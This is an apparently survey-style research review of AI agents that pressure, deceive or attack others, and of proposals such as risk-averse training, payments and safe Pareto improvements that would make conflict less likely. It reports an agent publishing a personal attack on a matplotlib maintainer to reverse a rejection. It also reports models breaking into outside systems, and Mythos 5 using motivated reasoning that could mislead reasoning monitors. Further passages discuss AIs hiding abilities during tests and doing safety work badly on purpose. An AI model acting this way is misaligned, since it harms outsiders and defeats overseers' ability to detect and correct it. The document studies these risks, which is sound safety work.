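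Agents have also pressured people outside of tests. Anthropic describes a case in which an autonomous agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a software library for drawing graphs. A human maintainer rejected the change, and the agent published a personal attack on him to try to make him reverse the decision. We can't tell from one case how common this is, but the attack resembles something earlier sections discussed in theory, punishing someone for refusing a demand.

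### Why the models attacked

Misunderstanding explains some incidents better than others. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. A faulty set-up had connected them to the internet, but their instructions said that they were in a simulation without internet access, so these models at least had some reason to think that nobody real was involved.

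Anthropic then searched about 481 million records of its models' work and found no other cases as serious. The rate of four in 481 million is only weakly reassuring, because most of those models probably never had an opportunity to attack an outsider. A first scan for signs of internet access picked out only 9.2 million records for closer review. In AISI's test, where models had internet access and a difficult task, Mythos 5 broke the limits in about a fifth of its runs.

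Mythos 5 kept attacking in replays of the July case where it could correctly say that the target was real, so a simple misunderstanding can't explain its behavior. Järviniemi and colleagues think it was using "motivated reasoning", meaning that it reached whatever conclusion let it continue. They listed 15 kinds of argument that they judged clearly invalid, and all the ones they observed supported the view that the maintainer was simulated. For instance, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants.

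Mythos 5 made more of these mistakes than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. The mistakes also make it harder to monitor an AI by reading its reasoning, because a monitor looking for signs of bad intent may find only a sincere-looking argument that nobody will get hurt.

Nothing in the case suggests that Mythos 5 acted out of spite or valued the attack for its own sake. The attack was a way to get the data, and the model largely stopped when the researchers forbade it. An agent that valued finishing its task and gave no weight to outsiders would fit the evidence better. But Mythos 5 argued that its victim was simulated, which such an agent would have no need to do unless it cared about the harm or the rules.

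Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that the cause is training that favours completing tasks. On this view, Mythos 5 learned to recognise harm when answering questions, but this carried over poorly to long and difficult work, where it had learned to keep trying. Their evidence is indirect because they didn't have the details of how Anthropic trained the model. But the explanation accounts for the gap between Mythos 5's answers and its actions, and it fits the broader finding that good behaviour learned in one setting often fails to spread to others.

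Whether a value or a habit lay behind the fake accounts affects what would prevent the next attack. A higher penalty will make an agent that weighs gains against losses attack less often, but an agent that presses on out of habit may never consider the penalty. If an agent doesn't compare gains and losses, a break-even probability is a poor guide to its behavior. In the replays that ended in an attack, the models explicitly considered harm to real people only 11% to 57% of the time, depending on the model.

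Awareness of being tested can push these results in either direction. A model that thinks its surroundings are fake may attack because it expects no one to suffer. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results it was getting were fabricated, so its 32% attack rate may overstate how often it would attack on the real internet. But a model that realises its good behaviour is being tested may restrain itself. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of such a test in only 2% of runs, while the newer Claude models, which rarely or never attacked, raised it far more often.

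We therefore don't know how much of the improvement in newer Claude models is real. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or greater awareness of testing. For Mythos 5, at least, awareness of testing does little to excuse its conduct, because it rarely suspected that its conduct was being tested, and the maintainer in the original incident was a real person.

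### Points and real stakes

A model can't use the points it wins in a prisoner's dilemma for anything. It has no unfinished project to lose if its simulated country is destroyed, and it plays the next game as if nothing had happened. So GPT-5.2's gambles at a deadline show how it plays a leader who is about to lose, but not whether an AI would risk something it had spent a year building.

This limitation matters less for agents that act for someone else. The company negotiator mentioned earlier, for example, doesn't bear the losses from a failed deal. If the company tells it to get the best possible terms, much as Payne and Alloui-Cros told their models to maximise their scores, it might well treat the negotiation like a game.

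If a capable model builds trust and then exploits it in even one game in these experiments, that is enough to show that such models can do so, but a hundred peaceful games wouldn't show that a model was safe, because its opponents might have been too quick to retaliate or the prize too small.

Most of the agent tests also involve only one agent. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, warn that interactions between agents from different organisations can cause failures that are beyond any single organisation's controls. An agent that never cheats its own user might still meet a supplier's agent that bluffs, and testing either agent alone wouldn't show how they would treat each other.

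A better experiment would give an agent a long-running project and resources it could really lose. Researchers would then vary its chance of success, the size of the prize and the penalty for failure, and see whether attacks became common at about the point the break-even formula predicts. None of these studies did all of that. Payne and Alloui-Cros came closest by varying the chance of retaliation, and only one of their two main models responded to it.

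None of these agents had an especially strange goal. They were trying to score points, win a crisis, free up storage or retrieve data, all at a human's request. These familiar goals were enough to produce betrayal, bluffing and an attack on a stranger's software. We can't tell from these experiments whether an AI that wanted something no human wants would have behaved any worse.

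## Proposals to make exploitation less attractive or conflict less likely

An agent has reason to attempt exploitation when it expects more utility from the attempt than from peace. To prevent such attempts, researchers have proposed ways to change what the agent values, make peace worth more to it, change the attempt's chance of success, or limit the damage when a threat fails. These proposals would matter less if ordinary alignment work prevented conflict anyway.

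### Would intent alignment be enough?

An AI is intent-aligned if it tries to do what its overseers want. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni think that if two rival companies each had such an AI, the AIs could still end up in a conflict that neither company would have endorsed on reflection. This could happen only if at least one AI lacked a skill needed to avoid conflict or misunderstood what its overseers wanted, and consulting the overseers failed to correct the mistake.

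Consulting the managers would often work, since an AI that wanted to serve its company would presumably check with them before doing anything irreversible. But there may be no time if a rival is about to commit itself to a demand. The AI might also know how bad its company would find a fight and still misjudge how the company would want to respond to a threat, because the managers may never have thought about it. Aligned AIs will also help their managers fight if the managers want to.

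Clifton and colleagues accept that much of the research on conflict can wait, because aligned AIs could soon do it much faster than people can. But an AI might make a disastrous commitment before the research is done. They suggest writing a manual for overseers, which might advise keeping AIs from some kinds of reasoning altogether, such as reasoning about distant superintelligences.

Work on conflict could also help if intent alignment fails. An AI with its own goal might start scheming at some point in training. Before then, developers may be able to influence whether it becomes hostile, even if they cannot predict its goal. For example, developers might train two AIs to guard vaults and keep whichever one human judges approve of more. Each AI might learn to care about approval, or about something that usually goes with approval, such as a tidy camera image. Either way, the contest favours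 an AI that wants its rival to have less of what it values. Judging the AIs separately would remove that pressure, even if nobody knew which goal they had learned.

### Training away spite

This argument assumes that hostility learned in one contest would carry over to other opponents. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR)'s *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), its researchers studied whether training on constant-sum games, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss, makes models spiteful more generally. They had not yet published the results, and CLR's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) lists no publication on the question.

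CLR has published more about personas, the characters a model can take on. Its researchers worked on the original study of emergent misalignment, and later found that models can become misaligned even when their training examples contain no bad behaviour. They also helped develop inoculation prompting, in which developers edit the training examples to include an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour. The model then tends to learn to behave this way when asked, rather than learning that it is the kind of AI that always does. CLR reports that Anthropic found this effective against cheating on tasks and the wider misalignment that cheating can cause.

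One of CLR's 2026 papers casts some doubt on such results, since a model may behave better in a test simply because the test prompt differs from the training prompts. CLR has since decided to concentrate on malevolent personas. This focus would help with spite and cruelty, but an AI without any ill will can still want its rival's machines.

### Making AIs cautious

A developer that can't reliably choose an AI's goal might still be able to choose its attitude to risk. *Risk-Averse AIs*, by Thornley and William MacAskill, recommends constant absolute risk aversion, as in the earlier example of an AI that would cooperate for $394. Such an AI would take a sure $39 over an even chance of $100 or nothing, but would prefer the gamble to a sure $37. Its choices don't depend on how much it already has, so it wouldn't become more willing to take risks as it got richer. Developers could also check its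 choices between gambles with a short calculation, which is easier than checking whether a million lines of code do what someone asked.

The $394 is the present value of a stream of payments of about ten cents a day, if the AI discounts future payments at 10% a year. Small payments might also persuade the AI to do work it would otherwise do badly on purpose. Suppose completing a safety task would lower its chance of a successful takeover from 50% to 49%. An AI that valued every unit of resources equally would want almost 2% of the universe in return, while the risk-averse AI would do the task for $1.99.

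Risk-averse AIs could still take risks on behalf of their users. Hedge fund traders are usually cautious with their own money, but their employers design bonuses to encourage them to take more risk with the fund's. Making AIs risk-averse can also help when much else about their alignment has failed. A risk-averse AI that wants to make paperclips is still misaligned, but a small payment is enough to buy it off.

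This caution may not appear by itself. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a fixed number of tokens and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. GPT-4.1 valued the gamble at 7.57 tokens, GPT-5.1 at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49, which the researchers treat as perfect risk neutrality. Newer models seem more likely to calculate average payoffs and choose the option with the higher one. GPT-5.6 Sol did so with little regard for what the payoff was or whether legal or moral constraints applied.

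Claude Opus 5 was more cautious, and Opus 5.5 was even more so and often refused to choose. So the trend towards neutrality isn't an inevitable result of making models more capable. *AI as Decision-Maker* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2025) studied 50 models and found that training for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty makes them more risk-averse. A 10% rise in a model's ethics score was associated with a 2% to 8% fall in its appetite for risk. Developers therefore seem able to influence models' attitudes to risk, though a model that calculates averages in a token game may be treating the game as an arithmetic problem.

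Deliberately training models to be risk-averse has had some success. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model to choose cautiously when the stakes were low. This caution carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to hypothetical choices with astronomical stakes.

In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) instead wrote descriptions of a cautious character and trained four models to act as if they were always given one. Statements such as "I am risk-averse" worked better than rules for particular situations. When the researchers changed the test's format, for example by replacing numerical probabilities with words, the best character-trained versions of the two Qwen models made the desired choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57%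 for models trained directly on the original format. On the two Gemma models, the direct methods did as well or better.

Training the models to be cautious had side effects. One Gemma model became too cautious, which might encourage the petty theft discussed earlier. All four models also preferred immediate reward more strongly. Thompson warned that short-sighted AIs might grab everything at once, so the training could make some kinds of exploitation more likely.

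The main objection is that nobody can safely test an AI's caution by offering it a real chance to take over the world. A commenter on *Risk-Averse AIs* finds it implausible that the training would carry over to such a chance if the AI was otherwise badly misaligned. The commenter also thinks a cautious AI might wait until a takeover was likely to succeed.

Caution can also make an AI easier to exploit. In the earlier example of a war at even odds that would destroy a fifth of the resource, A wouldn't accept less than 40%. If A is cautious, with utility equal to the square root of its share, it will accept anything above 20%, so B can demand almost 80%. This doubles the range of deals that both prefer to war, which makes war less likely, but it also lets B take much more without fighting. A company might therefore hesitate to make its AI cautious unless its rivals did the same.

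Another approach is to give an AI what it wants when doing so takes few resources. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* suggests that an AI whose unintended desire was satisfied might concentrate on safety work that humans find hard to check. The post presents this as a fallback, because not creating the desire would be better. The approach offers little protection against an AI that wants more machines.

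### Paying AIs to keep the peace

Offering to pay an AI makes peace more attractive to it only if it expects to be paid. *Risk-Averse AIs* describes ways to make such offers believable. At the lighter end, individuals could make personal promises, or a company could set up a team to pay its AIs. A charitable trust could have a legal duty to meet AIs' reasonable requests. At the other end, AIs could own property and sign contracts.

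AIs have unusual reasons to doubt the offers they receive. A developer controls nearly everything its AI sees, and people who test AIs may make offers they don't intend to honour. Developers could reserve one channel for genuine offers and publish their commitments in records that are hard to fake. Small payments also help, because a company can make them often enough to build a reputation for honouring its offers. The $394 payment would rise to about $633 for work that takes five years to evaluate.

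But the AI would work for whoever it trusted most. If it thought its developer was 51% likely to pay it $394 and a criminal was at most 50% likely to pay, it would turn down the criminal's offer of the whole universe. If it instead thought the criminal was 52% likely to pay, it would accept an offer of $400. Thornley and MacAskill expect AIs to trust their developers more than outsiders, partly because an outsider's offer might be a test.

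Humans would also have to trust the AI not to spend its earnings on a rebellion. Thornley and MacAskill compare paying the AI to a dictator giving his generals expensive wine. The generals already command troops, so the wine hardly makes a coup easier, but it might make them less inclined to attempt one.

The most useful thing to get from a deal with an AI might be its admission that its goals are misaligned. Another commenter on *Risk-Averse AIs* doubts that companies would respond well to such an admission. They might refuse to deploy a model that accepted the deal and keep retraining until they had one that didn't. The new model might be better aligned, or it might just have learned to hide its misalignment. The commenter also expects people to take a failed takeover attempt much more seriously than evidence an AI gave as part of a deal.

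Barnett favours giving AIs property and contract rights, as do Salib and Goldstein. These rights would let an AI rely on courts rather than on one company's goodwill, but the AI would also have to trust future governments not to repeal them. Mohseni's model also suggests that trade protects humans less once AIs need little from them.

### Agreements made before anyone has won

Some deals are possible only while both sides are unsure who will win. In an example from Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), the United States and China each have 10 units of resources and a 50% chance of using AI to gain an overwhelming advantage. The winner would end up with 10,000 units and the loser with 1. If each country's utility is the logarithm of its resources, the contest is worth the same to it as a guaranteed 100 units. An agreement to take 5,000 each would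 be far better for both.

Once one country is almost certain to win, it has little reason to share. In this example, the favourite would still accept an equal split with a 90% chance of winning but not with a 95% chance. The agreement also requires both sides to be risk-averse. If they valued every unit equally and the contest destroyed nothing, each would reject 5,000 units because it could expect 5,000.5 from the contest. Two AIs trained to be risk-averse could therefore reach agreements like this one that two risk-neutral AIs would reject.

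The agreement is hardest to keep after one side pulls ahead. Forethought suggests the two countries could grow at the same rate, so that neither could ever win by betraying the other once. Each would need to see what the other is building, but some decisive technologies may be easy to hide. The countries could instead jointly build an armed force run by AIs bound to enforce the treaty. They would have to trust those AIs and anyone who could tamper with them.

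A more modest agreement could cover only the next 20 years. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories didn't know how valuable the continent's resources would turn out to be. But if one side was much stronger at renegotiation, it could demand new terms, so both sides might race to become the stronger one.

People might also sign away too much before they understood what it was worth. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth, and most people sold theirs almost immediately for very little. Forethought therefore suggests limits on early deals between individuals, such as a 10% cap on the share of future resources anyone can stake, or an arbitrator who can cancel a deal that was clearly unwise when it was made.

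### Measuring and limiting AIs

Humans and AIs could reach a settlement more easily if they agreed about who would win a war. Goldstein recommends better tests of the abilities that would matter in a war, more research into how AIs make decisions, and war games that include AIs. He also suggests designing AIs to analyse evidence much as humans do. But an AI might hide its abilities during such tests to avoid being halted, as in Mohseni's model.

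Goldstein proposes limiting how fast AI capabilities grow and restricting the ability of AIs to improve other AIs, to prevent sudden shifts in power. Humans would then have less reason to attack early. But every leading developer would have to follow these limits, and one that secretly broke them could gain the kind of advantage they were meant to prevent.

Other remedies would give humans and AIs more shared interests if they did fight. Humans could keep civilian and military AIs separate. They could also give AIs a territory, perhaps in Antarctica, so that a war might be about its borders rather than everything, though a secure territory would also give AIs a base from which to demand more. Goldstein also revives an idea Szilard proposed in 1955. Humans could publish a list of penalties for military actions. If AIs destroyed a particular city, for example, they would lose a particular computing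 cluster. This might help to limit a war.

Goldstein would also include AIs in democratic institutions, either as citizens of existing countries or in a democratic state of their own. Many scholars think that democracies almost never go to war with one another, but it isn't clear that this would hold for AIs. One common explanation is that voters suffer in wars and can remove leaders who start them, but an AI with backups might not suffer much. An AI that could make a million copies of itself the day before an election would also be a problem.

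Some of these proposals could reduce one risk while increasing another. Goldstein suggests building AIs that think in very different ways to make it harder for them to unite against humans, but such AIs might disagree more about who would win a war, which could make war more likely. Giving each AI a strong loyalty to one country could prevent an alliance of AIs but make wars between countries more dangerous.

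### When openness and commitment backfire

*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) shows that an honest and well-informed AI can harm the side it is trying to help. In one example, a defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and an attacker doesn't know which. The table gives both sides' payoffs for each of the attacker's options.

| Attacker's choice | Defender's payoff if strong | Defender's payoff if weak | Attacker's payoff if defender is strong | Attacker's payoff if defender is weak |
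|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major attack | 0 | −10 | −2 | 3 |
| Minor attack | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| No attack | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

Without more information, the attacker expects 0.5 from a major attack, 1.5 from a minor one and 1 from not attacking, so it makes a minor attack and the defender gets 2.

Now suppose the defender has an AI that can prove how strong it is. If the defender is strong, the AI will prove it, and the attacker will stay away. But the attacker can then infer that a defender whose AI offers no proof is weak, and will launch a major attack. The defender gets 3 when strong and −10 when weak, so its average payoff falls from 2 to −3.5. The attacker has no reason to agree to ignore what it learns, because its average payoff rises from 1.5 to 2.5.

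This is a serious problem for mutual inspection. A country or an AI with nothing to hide gains by allowing inspection, and everyone then treats refusal as a sign of weakness. Even private advice can harm the one who receives it. In another example, an AI gives useful information only to the defender, but the attacker knows about the AI and changes its own plans, which lowers the defender's payoff from 3 to 2.

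The same paper's main theorem concerns contests in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Suppose an AI gives everyone the same advice, and the advice always lets the defender work out its best strategy. In a broad class of these contests, an attacker at least as good at calculating as the defender can also work out its own best strategy. Published research on the weaknesses of an AI or its defences could have a similar effect.

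In both examples of harmful disclosure, the defender would do better if its AI could commit to staying silent. Commitments to retaliate are riskier. In Payne's simulated crises, conflict sped up when both sides were highly credible. Forethought suggests that countries could give AIs the authority to punish any breach of a treaty, even when punishment no longer served a purpose. If two such systems each had a 1% chance per year of mistaking an accident for a breach, there would be about a 33% chance of at least one mistaken punishment within 20 years.

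### Making failed threats less destructive

A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how agents bargain that leaves each of them at least as well off as before, whatever happens. In the data centre example, a fight over 100 units left the winner with 80 and the loser with none. Suppose A and B agree that if negotiations fail, they will hold a lottery instead, in which each has the same chance of winning as in the fight. The winner gets 90 units and the loser gets 10. Whoever wins, each gets 10 units more than if they had fought with the same result.

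This holds only if they negotiate as they would have before. Losing is now less harmful, so each might be tempted to make bolder demands. They would have to agree to bargain as if a real fight would follow, and each would have to trust the other to do so.

One side, the potential victim, can seek a similar improvement by adopting a surrogate goal. It starts to care about something harmless, in the hope that others will threaten that instead of something valuable. Suppose A and B have 50 units each, and A threatens to destroy 30 of B's units unless B hands over 20. A would lose 10 units by carrying out the threat. B's owner then redesigns B to mind the deletion of a worthless file as much as the loss of those 30 units. A now threatens to delete the file instead, and would also lose 10 units by doing so, perhaps because B has protected the file well. B is 60% likely to give in to either threat.

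| | A threatens the machines | A threatens the file |
|---|---|---|
| B gives in | A has 70, B has 30 | A has 70, B has 30 |
| B refuses | A has 40, B has 20 | A has 40, B has 50 |
| Average | A has 58, B has 26 | A has 58, B has 38 |

A does just as well as before, and B's owner does better because B no longer loses any machines when it refuses. B could make deleting the file slightly easier to give A a reason to switch. The surrogate goal removes most of the damage when the threat fails, but A can still exploit B, since B gives in just as often.

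Caring about the file can leave B worse off if the details are wrong. If A lost nothing by deleting the file, it would gain from threatening to do so, however unlikely B was to give in. Suppose B would give in only 30% of the time. A wouldn't threaten the machines, because it would expect to end up with 49 units rather than 50, but it would threaten the file, and B would have 44 units on average instead of 50. The proposal also works only if A believes that B really cares about the file, and if caring about both the file and the machines doesn't make B a better target. CLR likewise says that some attempts to promote safe Pareto improvements might undermine them.

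CLR considers these improvements one of the most robust ways to prevent catastrophic conflict between AIs. In February 2026 it held a workshop on what AI companies could do to encourage them, and in April it published a research agenda. It has also begun to test whether models will make commitments that unwisely rule out such improvements. An AI that had irrevocably committed to wrecking B's machines, for example, could no longer accept the file as a substitute. CLR calls this testing initial work and reports no figures from it. It is building a benchmark of how well models understand and reason about safe Pareto improvements, but says a shortage of researchers is slowing the whole programme.
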